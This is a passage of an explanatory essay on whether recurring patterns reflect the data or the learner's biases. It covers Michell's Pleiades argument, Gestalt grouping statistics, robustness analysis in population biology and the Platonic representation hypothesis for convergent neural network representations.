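James Forbes, a Scottish physicist, attacked Michell's inference in the nineteenth century. Part of the trouble is what "random" means. If stars land independently and every position is equally likely, the result is not an even spread. It has clumps and gaps. And any exact arrangement of 1,500 stars is fantastically improbable, including one that nobody would look at twice. Improbability alone therefore can't count against chance. It counts only when some other explanation would make the same arrangement much more probable. In symbols,

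$$\frac{P(\text{connected}\mid\text{group})}{P(\text{chance}\mid\text{group})}=\frac{P(\text{group}\mid\text{connected})}{P(\text{group}\mid\text{chance})}\times\frac{P(\text{connected})}{P(\text{chance})}$$

Michell calculated only $P(\text{group}\mid\text{chance})$. To get the odds that the Pleiades are a physical group, he would also have needed the last fraction, the odds of a connection before anyone looked at the stars' positions. Nobody in 1767 had a good way to estimate it.

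His argument still has some force without that number. If a hypothesis makes a tight group very unlikely, and gravity would readily produce one, finding the group is a reason to doubt the hypothesis. But the hypothesis is only that stars are scattered evenly and independently, and it would also be false if stars crowded toward one band of the sky without being bound to each other. Michell was careful to leave the cause open, naming gravity as one possibility, along with some other law or an act of the Creator.

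Hindsight is a harder problem, because Michell had seen the Pleiades before he decided which stars to count, which one to put at the centre and what distances to use. If the sky had contained a perfect ring of stars instead, he might have worked out the odds against rings. A fair calculation would multiply the probability by the number of patterns that would have struck him just as much. Nobody knows that number, but even if it were a thousand, the odds against the Pleiades would only fall from 2.1 billion to one to 2.1 million to one. Michell also mentions evidence that played no part in picking out the group, Robert Hooke's count of 78 stars in the Pleiades with a twelve-foot telescope.

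The same allowance undermines Michell's argument about his other example, the pair Beta Capricorni. He assumed that about 230 stars were as bright as these two and put the odds against a chance pairing at about 80 to 1. Hughes and Cartwright point out that one of the two is much fainter than the other, and that the sky has about 5,570 stars at least as bright as the faint one. With the right numbers, the probability of such a close pair arising somewhere by chance is 21%, too high for their closeness to be good evidence that the stars are related. Michell was nevertheless right that these two stars belong to one system.

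Nearby is Alpha Capricorni, another pair visible without a telescope, but its two stars are aligned only by chance. They are 6.3 minutes of arc apart and more similar in brightness than the real pair's. With Hughes and Cartwright's formula for the number of stars at each brightness, the probability of such a pair arising by chance is about 16%, slightly lower than for the real pair. Astronomers needed a different kind of evidence to tell real pairs from chance ones. William Herschel supplied it in 1803 and 1804 by showing that the two stars in many pairs revolve around each other.

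### Physical groups and chance alignments

Measurements of distance and motion have since shown which other famous asterisms are real groups. The Hyades are a true cluster, like the Pleiades. Five of the Big Dipper's seven stars travel through space together, but the stars at the tip of the handle and the outer lip of the bowl are not part of that group. The three stars of Orion's Belt are young and formed in the same large region, but they are too far apart to count as a cluster. The five stars in Cassiopeia's W have no special connection and lie at very different distances, from about 50 light years to several hundred.

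All of these groups recur across cultures, but the Pleiades, the Hyades, Orion's Belt and the Big Dipper recur much more widely than Cassiopeia and the Southern Pointers. Physical connection may therefore have some influence, though there are too few groups to test this. Such a link wouldn't require people to detect anything physical, because stars that formed together are often close together in the sky, and people favour close groups. The link is also loose. If we took recurrence as proof that a group is real, we would wrongly accept Cassiopeia and the Southern Pointers.

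People might do better if they could see how far away the stars are. *A Century of Gestalt Psychology in Visual Perception* (Wagemans, Elder and colleagues, 2012) describes a 1964 experiment that suggests this. Irvin Rock and Leonard Brosgole showed people an array of glowing beads in a dark room. The beads were closer together vertically than horizontally, so people who faced the array directly saw columns. They then slanted the array until foreshortening made the horizontal gaps look smaller than the vertical ones. People now saw rows with one eye covered, but with both eyes open they could perceive the slant and again saw columns, which matched the real spacing.

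Stars are too far away for two eyes to help in judging their distance, so everyone on Earth, like the person with one eye covered, has to group them by their apparent spacing.

### What ordinary scenes teach about grouping

Human vision may group nearby elements because in most scenes they do belong together. Two nearby bits of edge in a photograph, for example, are often part of the same object. Egon Brunswik and Joe Kamiya made an early attempt to test this in the 1950s, and later researchers repeated the test with computers and many more images.

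In *Ecological Statistics of Gestalt Laws for the Perceptual Organization of Contours* (2002), James Elder and Richard Goldberg had people trace the contours they saw in photographs. Software matched each tracing to a sequence of short edge segments in the image. The researchers then compared pairs of consecutive segments on the same contour with pairs drawn at random. For each cue, such as the distance $x$ between two segments, this gives a likelihood ratio:

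$$L(x)=\frac{P(x\mid\text{consecutive on one contour})}{P(x\mid\text{random pair})}$$

A ratio above 1 is evidence that the segments belong together. Elder and Goldberg measured proximity, similarity in brightness, and good continuation, meaning how smoothly one segment leads into the other. These three cues were roughly uncorrelated, so multiplying their ratios gives a good estimate of the combined evidence.

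Wagemans and colleagues report that proximity alone removed about 75% of the uncertainty about which segments to group, while good continuation and similarity removed about 10% each. The small contribution of good continuation may help explain why Kemp and colleagues, and later Kelly and colleagues, found that it had no clear effect on constellations. If it helps so little in photographs full of smooth outlines, its effect would probably be hard to detect among scattered points.

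Elder and Goldberg also found that the frequency of gaps between consecutive segments falls off as a power of their size:

$$P(d)\propto d^{-2.92}$$

so a gap twice as wide is about 7.6 times rarer. In an earlier study of perception from 1961, Oyama had found that the strength of grouping also declines as a power of distance, with an exponent of 2.89. Wagemans and colleagues take this close match as a strong indication that human vision is optimally tuned to the proximity of things in natural scenes. (Elder is one of the review's authors, so this is not an outside verdict on the result.)

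However, the match depends on the tracings. Elder and Goldberg measured the contours that people perceived, and if people join nearby segments out of habit, their tracings will contain many nearby segments whatever the scene is like. Geisler, who has used the same kind of data, says the "central assumption" of this approach is that people can sometimes segment images accurately enough to provide an approximate ground truth. That is plausible for a photograph of a cup or a horse, because people know what those objects look like and don't have to rely on proximity, but less plausible for a tangle of branches.

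Sigman, Cecchi and colleagues avoided the problem in *On a common circle* by not using tracings. They ran a filter over about 4,000 black-and-white photographs to find the pixels that lay on an edge and sort each edge into one of 16 orientations. Then they counted how often each pair of orientations occurred at every offset up to 256 pixels horizontally and vertically, or a little over four degrees of the visual field.

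The most common arrangement was two edges with the same orientation on the same straight line. When the orientations differed, the edges tended to lie where both could touch a single circle. If the two edges have angles $\varphi$ and $\psi$, the line between them must then have an angle of

$$\frac{\varphi+\psi}{2}\quad\text{or}\quad\frac{\varphi+\psi}{2}+90^\circ$$

For edges at 20° and 40°, that means 30° or 120°. The rule has no adjustable parameters, so its agreement with the photographs didn't come from fitting. Sigman and colleagues suggest that it arises from the smooth boundaries of objects, because a circular arc is the smoothest curve between two edges that point in different directions.

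So good continuation reflects something in photographs that doesn't depend on human judgement. The evidence for proximity is weaker without the tracings. Sigman and colleagues found that the correlation between edges on the same vertical line fell off with an exponent of only 0.6, so doubling the distance reduced it by a factor of about 1.5. Wagemans and colleagues attribute the difference from 2.92 to the choice of pairs, since Sigman and colleagues included edges that belonged to different contours or to none. That explanation is reasonable, but it means that the exponent of 2.92, which agrees so well with human perception, appears only after people have marked which edges belong together.

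In 2001, Wilson Geisler and colleagues used both approaches, with and without human labels. According to Wagemans and colleagues, Geisler's team got results similar to those of Sigman's team on good continuation and found that people combine it with proximity nearly optimally. Geisler's team treated all pairs of edges on an object's boundary alike, including pairs on opposite sides of the object, while Elder and Goldberg used only consecutive pairs, which had a much stronger statistical association. Elder Lab's *Contour Stats* reports later measurements that fit this pattern, with good continuation most informative for neighboring edges and about half as informative for edges 64 steps apart along a contour.

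All of these studies deal with pairs of edges rather than whole objects. *The Effect of Local Orientation Change on the Detection of Contours* notes that statistics on pairs can't directly reveal the shape of longer contours. Seeing seven stars as a group may depend on relations that no pair contains, such as the even spacing people preferred in the experiment by Kelly and colleagues.

### Rules from the ground applied to the sky

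If vision acquired its grouping rules from ordinary scenes, the viewer's bias comes from earlier data, and shared data and shared bias overlap as explanations of recurrence. People everywhere may pick out Orion's Belt because they share a bias, and they may share that bias because they all live among solid objects with continuous surfaces. Similarly, in the case that Bencomo and colleagues cite, a network's specially prepared starting weights came from earlier training.

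Grouping things by nearness works on the ground but can fail in the sky. Wagemans and colleagues describe a theory in which grouping rules follow from the geometry of viewing. If two things are close together in an image, they are probably close together in the scene, because only an unusual viewpoint would bring distant things into line. This resembles Michell's reasoning about the Pleiades. However, the theory assumes that coincidences are rare, which isn't true when there are enough unconnected points. If the 918 stars in the catalogue of Kemp and colleagues were scattered at random, Michell's formula implies that about 32 pairs would lie within one degree of each other by accident, and a viewer who treated nearness as a sign of connection would be wrong about all of them.

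The scene studies also explain only part of the rule that Kemp and colleagues found, which favours bright stars over faint ones. Elder and Goldberg's brightness cue measures similarity, so two equally dim edges would match as well as two equally bright ones. Bright stars may attract attention first, but none of these studies tests that. The proximity rule also differs in form. In the constellation model, each extra degree of distance weakens a link by the same factor, whereas in a power law each doubling of the distance does. This difference matters less, since Wagemans and colleagues report that both forms fit laboratory data on dot patterns about equally well.

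It is also unclear when people would acquire such rules. The Gestalt psychologists, who first described them in the early twentieth century, mostly thought they were innate. Wagemans and colleagues review evidence that newborns already group things by lightness, and that infants group by proximity and good continuation at three or four months. Grouping by similarity of form appears only at six or seven months, and the ability to group contours keeps developing into the late teens. *Spike synchrony as a measure of Gestalt structure* attributes the sideways connections between cells in the primary visual cortex to visual experience, and Sigman and colleagues suggest a mechanism in which cells that are often active together strengthen their connections.

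Early onset is consistent with both learning and evolution. Infants see a great deal in three months, and evolution could have fitted the rules to the scenes our ancestors saw. One way to separate the two explanations would be to compare people from very different surroundings. Elder Lab found that the statistics of good continuation differ between man-made and natural objects, so if people learn this rule from what they see, people raised in a city should apply it somewhat differently from people raised in a forest.

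## What recurrence alone can and cannot show

Separately trained networks often develop matching features, and it is tempting to conclude that the features reflect the data. In full, the argument is:

1. The learners are independent. None of them copied another or a common source.
2. The learners have different biases.
3. The learners agree on a feature.
4. So the agreement comes from what the learners received, which is to say from the structure of the data.

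This is an argument from coincidence, and in everyday cases it works well. *The epistemic value of independent lies* (Harris, 2021) describes someone who steps on several scales from different manufacturers and suppliers, all of which show 300 pounds. Any one scale could be faulty, but it would be remarkable if they all had the same fault. If they might share a fault, though, their agreement shows only that the readings aren't due to chance. Today's neural networks are less independent than the scales in this example, because they come from a few developers who use much of the same data and many of the same methods.

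### Shared documents and copied models

Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, compared 44 vision and language models. They concede that complete independence of training data is "unattainable" at the scale of modern models. Language models such as Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo are trained on many of the same sources, including Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), GitHub, books and Wikipedia. The training data of vision models that learn from captioned web images also overlaps a good deal. Two models trained on the same encyclopedia article may share its mistakes, and that agreement would come from the data but not from the world the article describes.

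Shang and colleagues measured agreement by direction. They rotated one model's representations to line up with the other's as well as possible, then took pairs of inputs $i$ and $j$ and checked whether the step from one to the other points the same way in both models:

$$\cos(a_i-a_j,\ b_i-b_j)$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two models' vectors for input $i$. A score of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. On photographs and their captions, pairs of language models averaged 0.73, pairs of vision models 0.45, and mixed pairs 0.31.

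The mixed pairs, in which one model learned from images and the other from text, are the best evidence in the paper that shared documents are not the whole explanation. Even DINO, a vision model trained without captions, scored 0.306 with a Llama model. CLIP, which learns by matching images to captions, scored 0.311. Still, people choose what to photograph and what to write about, so images and text may both reflect what people pay attention to as well as facts about the world.

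Shang and colleagues also point to models whose training data differed greatly. A model trained on ImageNet and a CLIP model trained on captioned web images scored 0.38. But both learned from photographs, which share many regularities no matter who collects them.

The paper's last check was an untrained baseline, in which networks with random weights scored near zero. The paper concludes that architecture alone doesn't explain the agreement, and the result supports that. It doesn't rule out a shared preference for simple functions, because such a preference has no effect until training starts.

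One of Shang and colleagues' results points, if anything, towards the models' shared biases. Among vision models with the same training objective, the choice of dataset made little difference to the score. The objective did matter, and MAE, which learns by filling in missing parts of images, agreed with other models less than CLIP and DINO did. Like Mahner and colleagues' study, though, this comparison can't test the effect of what all the datasets have in common. Shang and colleagues say that separating shared training data from shared structure in the world "remains an open question".

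Networks can also become similar through distillation, in which engineers train a student network to imitate a teacher. Shang and colleagues took a vision model that had learned from labelled images and trained it to imitate CLIP for ten passes through the data. Training it to match the similarity CLIP computed for each pair of images raised its score with CLIP in the deep layers from 0.48 to 0.74. Training it to match CLIP's vector for each image raised the score to 0.62.

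Common ancestry has a similar effect. The researchers retrained a copy of CLIP to classify ImageNet photographs. After ten passes through the data, its deep layers still had a similarity score of 0.72 with those of the original, well above the average for separately trained vision models. Anyone who saw only these scores could mistake imitation or common ancestry for convergence.

Copying is often less direct than this. Developers train models on text that other models wrote, sometimes on purpose and sometimes because the text is on the web. Shang and colleagues did not test this indirect copying. Its effect could be weaker, because the student receives the teacher's words but not its activations.

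Berezkin's rule for detecting copied myths, that only arbitrary details are good evidence of contact, should apply to networks too. A shared quirk would be strong evidence of copying, whereas a shared curve detector is weak evidence. Truong and Phan found such quirks in five networks they trained on the same images of handwritten digits, changing only the starting weights and the order of the examples. They aligned the networks and applied each one's final layer to the activations of the others. From the pattern of outputs, they could identify which network the layer came from in all 20 pairings. They did not test whether these patterns would survive copying, so nobody can yet use them to trace one model's influence on another.

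### Biases that different networks share

Even without copying, the learners might all share the bias that produces the feature. Shang and colleagues compared 44 models that differ in size, objective and type of data, but all of them are transformers, a design in which each piece of the input can draw on information from other pieces. Nearly all the networks in this literature, including those that aren't transformers, also learn by some form of gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights by small amounts to reduce the error.

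A shared step like this can mislead people for years. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, describe the mesosome, a structure that biologists thought they had discovered inside bacteria in the 1950s and 1960s. Fitz-James saw mesosomes with both electron and light microscopes, after preserving the bacteria in several ways, and also claimed to see them in living cells. Others purified mesosomes and spent years trying to work out what they did. Most scientists now think the mesosome was an artefact of sample preparation, and new ways of preserving bacteria helped to show this.

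Stegenga and Menon allow different pieces of evidence to share some assumptions. Two instruments can safely rely on the same theory of optics, for example, if the theory is beyond doubt. Shared assumptions are a problem when they might be false. In the argument about networks, the doubtful assumption is that gradient descent and the usual architectures are not biased toward the feature in question, which is false if the bias explanation is correct.

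Whether the learners agree also depends on the measure. In Shang and colleagues' study, the language models averaged 0.91 on concepts such as "dog" and "cat" when comparing directions from one concept to another, but 0.36 when comparing the positions of the concepts themselves. A third measure, which compares the offset between two models on one input with their offset on another, gave scores of 0.87 to 0.96 even for networks with random weights. A high score is therefore evidence of shared learning only if untrained networks score low.

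### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a feature appears in several networks with the same design and the same training photographs. Let $D$ be the data explanation, $B$ the bias explanation and $R$ the recurrence. As with Michell's stars, we update by multiplying the starting odds of $D$ against $B$ by a ratio, here $P(R\mid D)/P(R\mid B)$.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the two explanations start out equally likely and that each makes recurrence 90% likely. Observing recurrence then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.9, or 1, so they stay even. Ten more networks of the same kind would each multiply the odds by 1 again, leaving them even.

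Recurrence isn't worthless, because it counts against accident. If features depended on the luck of the random start and a match were only 1% likely, a single match would favour either $D$ or $B$ over accident by 90 to 1. But it would not help anyone choose between $D$ and $B$. That requires an experiment for which they make different predictions:

| Result | Probability under $D$ | Probability under $B$ | Odds afterwards, starting from even |
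|---|---|---|---|
| Same learner, same data: feature recurs | 0.9 | 0.9 | Even |
| New learner, same data: feature recurs | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 to 1 for data |
| New learner, same data: feature is absent | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 to 1 for bias |
| Same learner, regularity removed: feature persists | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 to 1 for bias |
| Same learner, regularity removed: feature is absent | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 to 1 for data |

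None of the probabilities is 0 or 1, because experiments can go wrong. For example, a new learner might happen to share the relevant bias or be too weak to learn the feature.

The last two rows are lopsided because the bias explanation makes no firm prediction about training on images without curves. A network with a bias towards curves may or may not develop curve detectors from such images, since they contain little that would trigger the bias. The detectors' disappearance is therefore only weak evidence against the bias explanation, while their persistence would be a serious problem for the data explanation.

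Repeated results are also easy to overcount. If three new learners all developed the feature, multiplying the ratios would give 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. Stegenga and Menon point out that ratios multiply like this only when the results are conditionally independent, which here means that under either explanation, knowing one result would not help us predict the next. Suppose the three learners have different architectures but the same optimizer, and the bias comes from the optimizer. Then if one develops the feature, the others probably will too. In the extreme case where the three results always agree, they count as a single result, and the odds stay at 4 to 1.

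### The debate over agreement among models

Population biologists have argued about a similar inference since the 1960s. Their mathematical models all simplify nature, so it is hard to know whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966) proposed building several models that share a biological assumption but simplify differently, and trusting the results that all of them produce: "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Philosophers call this robustness analysis.

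One of Levins's examples is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions. He derived it from three models: one with two distinct environments, one with a continuous range of environments, and one with simple genetics.

He also gave an example of agreement that he did not trust. In a standard model of population growth,

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\frac{r\,x\,(K-x)}{K}$$

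$x$ is the size of the population, $r$ is its growth rate and $K$ is the number that the environment can support. The model implies that a higher growth rate leads to a smaller average population, and a quite different model with many predators and prey implies the same. Levins traced both results to an unintended side effect of the equations. When $x$ is above $K$, the right-hand side is negative, so a larger $r$ also makes the population shrink faster. Adding deaths from an outside predator to the first model can reverse the result.

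Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, attacked robustness analysis as a whole. Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, reconstructs their argument with three cases. If we know that at least one of the models is true, anything they all imply is true. If we know that all of them are false, or don't know whether any is true, their agreement is no evidence for what they imply. But scientists use robustness analysis because their models are all false in some respect.

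Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that each model has a part that may be true and a part that is merely convenient. Let $C$ be the part that all the models share, $V_1, V_2, \ldots$ the parts that vary, and $R$ the result. If $C$ implies $R$ in combination with every $V_i$, and the $V_i$ cover all the possibilities, then $C$ implies $R$ by itself:

$$(C\wedge V_1)\vee(C\wedge V_2)\vee\cdots\Rightarrow R \quad\text{becomes}\quad C\Rightarrow R$$

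If the $V_i$ cover only some of the possibilities, the conclusion is less certain, but a wider range of them makes it more so.

This is a good answer to Orzack and Sober, and it also shows what is wrong with the argument from recurrence. For networks, $R$ is the feature and $C$ is whatever the networks have in common. Agreement suggests that $C$ is enough to produce the feature. But $C$ includes both shared data and shared biases, and we can't tell from agreement alone which is responsible.

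Weisberg's main example shows how one can go further. In the simplest model of predators and prey, the ratio of the average predator population to the average prey population is

$$\rho=\frac{rb}{m}$$

where $r$ is the growth rate of the prey, $m$ is the death rate of the predators, and $b$ is the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring. A pesticide that kills both species lowers $r$ and raises $m$, so $\rho$ falls and the prey gain relative to the predators. The same thing happens in models that limit the number of prey or the appetite of the predators. Weisberg doesn't stop at this agreement. The next steps are to find the structure in the models that causes the effect, and to check whether real populations have it. For networks, the equivalent would be to find out how training produces a feature, and not just to count the networks that have it.

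### Tests that rule something out

Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* argues that agreement between tests supports a hypothesis when each new test could have ruled out a rival explanation. The standard example is Brownian motion, which the botanist Robert Brown saw in 1827 when pollen grains jiggled in water. He suspected that the unusual pollen he was using might be responsible, but other kinds of pollen moved as well. The movement might have been a sign of life, but powdered minerals moved too. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting, and the motion continued. By the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin could conclude that it came from within the liquid.

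Schupbach notes that many of these experiments were nearly identical, so they were not independent in any strong sense. They were persuasive because each one changed the factor that a rival explanation relied on. By this standard, another hundred ImageNet classifiers of the same design would add almost no evidence, but a single network that learned in a different way could add a lot.

In *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris (2025) accepts this account for experiments like Brown's but argues that it fails for many sets of theoretical models. A fact about the world doesn't act on equations, so it can't by itself explain why several of them give the same answer. The explanation must also include the claim that the models are adequate for detecting the fact. Trained networks are more like Brown's experiments, because the data affect what they learn.

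### Data or bias, compared with what?

In his reply to Orzack and Sober, Levins listed "heredity versus environment" among the false dichotomies that had plagued biology. "Data or bias?" can also be a false dichotomy unless we say what we are comparing the actual case with. Two thought experiments about the night sky make this clearer.

If the same people had lived under a sky with every star just as bright but moved to a random position, nobody would have picked out Orion's Belt, because its three stars would almost certainly have been far apart. But different cultures would probably still have picked out the same groups as each other, made up of whichever bright stars happened to be close together.

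Viewers of our sky who all grouped stars by colour and ignored distance would also agree with each other. They might join reddish Betelgeuse to reddish Aldebaran, and they would not pick out Orion's Belt from the many other blue-white stars.

The Belt disappears in both cases, so its recurrence depends on both the sky and the viewers. The cultures would still agree with one another in both cases, because they would all have the same sky and the same grouping rule. To find out what their agreement depends on, we would have to vary the sky or the rule from one culture to another. If each culture had its own rule and the Belt still recurred, the arrangement of the stars would be the better explanation. If each had its own sky but the same rule, they would share a type of group, such as tight clusters of bright stars, but no particular groups.

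History offers neither comparison, because every culture has had human eyes and largely the same stars.

With networks, researchers can choose the comparison. The data explain why an ordinary image classifier has curve detectors and one trained on random noise does not. The same classifier's biases can also explain why it has curve detectors when a different learner gets equally good results from the same photographs without them.

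### Convergence and parallelism in evolution

Biologists face much the same problem when separate lineages evolve the same trait. They call it convergence when similar environments favoured the trait, which corresponds to the data explanation. They call it parallelism when the lineages share a way of developing that made the trait easy to evolve, which corresponds to the bias explanation. Dolphins and ichthyosaurs, a group of extinct marine reptiles, are an example of convergence, since both have streamlined bodies that reduce drag in water. Stickleback fish are an example of parallelism, since several freshwater populations have separately lost their pelvic spines through changes to the same stretch of DNA.

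The line between them is not sharp. Life in fresh water may have favoured the loss of the spines, while shared genetics made one route to it easier than others. One way to study such cases is to consider the trait and its mechanism separately. In networks, a matching feature built from different connections would look more like convergence. Matching connections would suggest a shared bias, but more weakly than in biology, because there may be only one efficient way to compute something as simple as a curve.

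Biologists have not settled this question by counting cases either. Species in similar environments sometimes evolve different solutions, and a trait can recur for reasons other than natural selection for that trait. Some biologists therefore want researchers to combine comparisons between species with direct measurements of selection.

### What each explanation predicts

Besides changing the data or the learner, researchers can test untrained networks, which can show whether an architecture produces a feature by itself. They can also change the measuring tool to check that the similarity is real, though this doesn't show whether shared data or shared biases caused it. Shang and colleagues demonstrated the need for this check with artificial data that had a true correlation of 0.1. The score was 0.09 when the two sets of vectors could only be rotated or reflected to fit each other, but 0.15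 when any linear transformation was allowed.

| Test | Data explanation predicts | Bias explanation predicts | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the data, keep the learner | The feature disappears without the regularity and survives in any data that contain it | The feature may persist without the regularity, or be absent from data that contain it | The new data may still contain the regularity in another form |
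| Change the learner, keep the data | The feature survives | The feature disappears, or another takes its place | The new learner may share the relevant bias, or be too weak to learn the feature |
| Remove training | The feature is absent | The feature is present if the architecture alone produces it, and absent if the bias acts during learning | Some measures give high scores to random networks |
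| Change the measuring tool | A real match survives | A real match survives | A flexible tool can create a match, and a strict one can miss it |

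## The argument that networks converge on the structure of the world

Photographs and text are about as different as two kinds of training data can be. If a network trained on one still learns features similar to those of a network trained on the other, both have presumably picked up something that lies behind photographs and text alike. This idea is the core of the Platonic representation hypothesis, the fullest statement of the data explanation. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, arguing that networks with different data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. Photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows, and a network that learns enough from either should end up with a model of the things that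 cast them.

The hypothesis is about how a network arranges its inputs, not about whether individual neurons match. Huh and colleagues describe the arrangement by a table of similarities, called a kernel:

$$K(i,j)=\langle f(x_i),\,f(x_j)\rangle$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the network's vector for input $i$, and the angle brackets stand for the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds the results. An image model and a text model usually have different numbers of units, so their vectors can't be compared directly. But if every image has a caption, each model yields a table of dot products with the same rows and columns, and these tables can be compared.

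### Two measures of agreement

Mutual nearest neighbours is a score for how often two models agree on which items lie closest to a given item. For each of $n$ items, take the set $N_k(i)$ of its $k$ nearest neighbours in each model and count the overlap:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the whole tables. It first shifts each model's vectors so that their average is zero. With $\bar K$ and $\bar L$ as the resulting tables,

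$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}\bar L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}^2\ \sum_{i,j}\bar L_{ij}^2}}$$

Both scores run from 0 to 1, but they can give very different results. Suppose two models represent each of six items by a single number, and that the two items in each pair below are a hair's breadth apart:

| Items | Position in model A | Position in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, wolf | −1 | −1 |
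| Car, truck | 0 | 1 |
| Apple, pear | 1 | 0 |

With $k=1$, every item has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the mutual nearest neighbour score is 1. If model B had put the dog next to the car and the wolf next to the truck, only the apple and the pear would have kept their neighbours, and the score would be 2/6, or 0.33. For the models in the table, the numerator of CKA is 4 and the denominator is 16, which gives only 0.25. CKA is lower because only one model places vehicles between animals and fruit, even though both group the same items together.

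Huh and colleagues tried CKA first and found only "a very weak trend" towards agreement. They then chose mutual nearest neighbours with $k=10$, reasoning that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter much. Their reason is sensible and they were open about the choice, but the trend is weaker evidence because they picked the measure after seeing that CKA barely showed it.

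Huh and colleagues used this measure to compare 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more test tasks also agreed more with each other. They then gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with the vision models. However, the highest scores were only about 0.16, compared with about 0.01 for chance. They left open whether 0.16 means strong agreement plus noise or poor agreement with major differences left to explain.

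### Why similarity should follow co-occurrence

The hypothesis also rests on a derivation for an idealised world, which consists of a sequence of separate events. A camera turns each event into an image and a writer turns each into a sentence. Some events tend to happen close together in time, and pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often they do so than chance would predict:

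$$\text{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

$P(a,b)$ is the probability that a pair of nearby moments consists of $a$ and $b$. Suppose snow and skiing each have a probability of 0.01 and occur together with a probability of 0.002. If they were independent, they would occur together with a probability of 0.0001. The actual probability is 20 times that, so the PMI is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. Independent events have a PMI of 0.

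The derivation shows that one kind of network, a contrastive learner, ends up with similarities that equal PMI.

1. The network receives pairs of images. In a share $q$ of the pairs, the images come from nearby moments. In the rest, each image is an independent draw from the whole sequence. The network has to judge which kind of pair it has been given.

2. By Bayes' rule, the odds that images $a$ and $b$ come from nearby moments are

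$$\frac{q\,P(a,b)}{(1-q)\,P(a)\,P(b)}$$

3. The logarithm of these odds is $\text{PMI}(a,b)$ plus $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, which is the same for every pair.

4. The network gives its estimate of the log odds as the dot product of its two image vectors. With unlimited data and perfect training, the estimate is correct, so the dot product equals PMI plus a constant.

5. Every event has exactly one image and exactly one sentence. Two images therefore occur together exactly as often as the events behind them, and so do the two sentences. If $x_a$ and $y_a$ are the image and the sentence for event $z_a$, then

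$$\langle f_{\text{img}}(x_a),f_{\text{img}}(x_b)\rangle-c_{\text{img}}=\text{PMI}(z_a,z_b)=\langle f_{\text{text}}(y_a),f_{\text{text}}(y_b)\rangle-c_{\text{text}}$$

So the two networks have the same table of similarities, apart from a constant, even though neither has had any contact with the other's data. (For dot products to match PMI exactly, the probabilities must also meet a technical condition of smoothness.)

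Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colours. They counted how often pairs of colours appear within four pixels of each other in small photographs, and arranged the colours so that those with high PMI were close together. They also arranged 20 colours by how language models represent their names. Both arrangements roughly matched a standard map of how similar colours look to people. However, colour is an unusually favourable case, because a few dimensions describe it almost completely.

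The derivation fixes only the dot products, so two networks could satisfy the hypothesis perfectly and still have no matching neurons if one network's vectors were a rotated copy of the other's.

### What the derivation assumes

Step 5 requires each observation to preserve everything about the underlying event, but real photographs and captions don't. "A dog on a beach" describes many photographs, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example from Huh and colleagues. They suggest a weaker version for such cases, in which agreement is limited by the information the two observations share. In line with this, they found that language models agreed more with vision models when the captions were more detailed.

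Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, proved a version of the hypothesis for JEPAs, which learn by predicting their representation of one view of an input from their representation of another. Their version holds if images and text agree on which states of the world form matching pairs, but it also assumes that observations lose no information. They acknowledge that real observations do lose information, and that networks with finite data also rely on inductive bias. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) disputes one of the proofs.

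Another of Balestriero and LeCun's results is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. Most language models are trained to predict the next word, and this training leads a network to use part of its representation for details specific to text. No rotation can match that part to an image model's representation.

It is also unclear how much the derivation has to do with reality. Huh and colleagues say an event could be any variable that indexes the observations, not necessarily a state of the world. In that case, the shared structure is a fact about the data, however the data came about. If newspapers mention sharks mostly when one attacks someone, "shark" and "attack" will have a high PMI in text even if sharks rarely attack.

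Philosophical critics raise related objections. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models arrange meanings in similar ways, but objects that representations can't converge on a probability distribution over events, because such a distribution is not a representation. The table of PMI values is a better candidate for an endpoint, because a network's dot products can equal those values. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations can't settle what a representation is about. The problem resembles telling a fur detector from a dog detector, and it means that two networks could agree closely while both track something other than what researchers think.

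### Three pressures towards convergence

The derivation describes a perfect learner. To explain why real networks should come to agree, Huh and colleagues name three pressures:

- **Many tasks.** Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so networks that can do more have fewer options.
- **Greater capacity.** If there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to find it.
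- **Simplicity.** Networks favour simple ways of fitting their data, and Huh and colleagues suggest that larger networks do so more strongly.

The first pressure comes mainly from the data and what a network must do to fit them. The third is an inductive bias. The argument needs it because networks that give the same answers on all their training data can still work differently inside. So the hypothesis explains convergence by shared data but depends partly on shared biases. Huh and colleagues also mention a bias among the people who build networks, who often want them to reason like humans and favour designs that run well on existing hardware.

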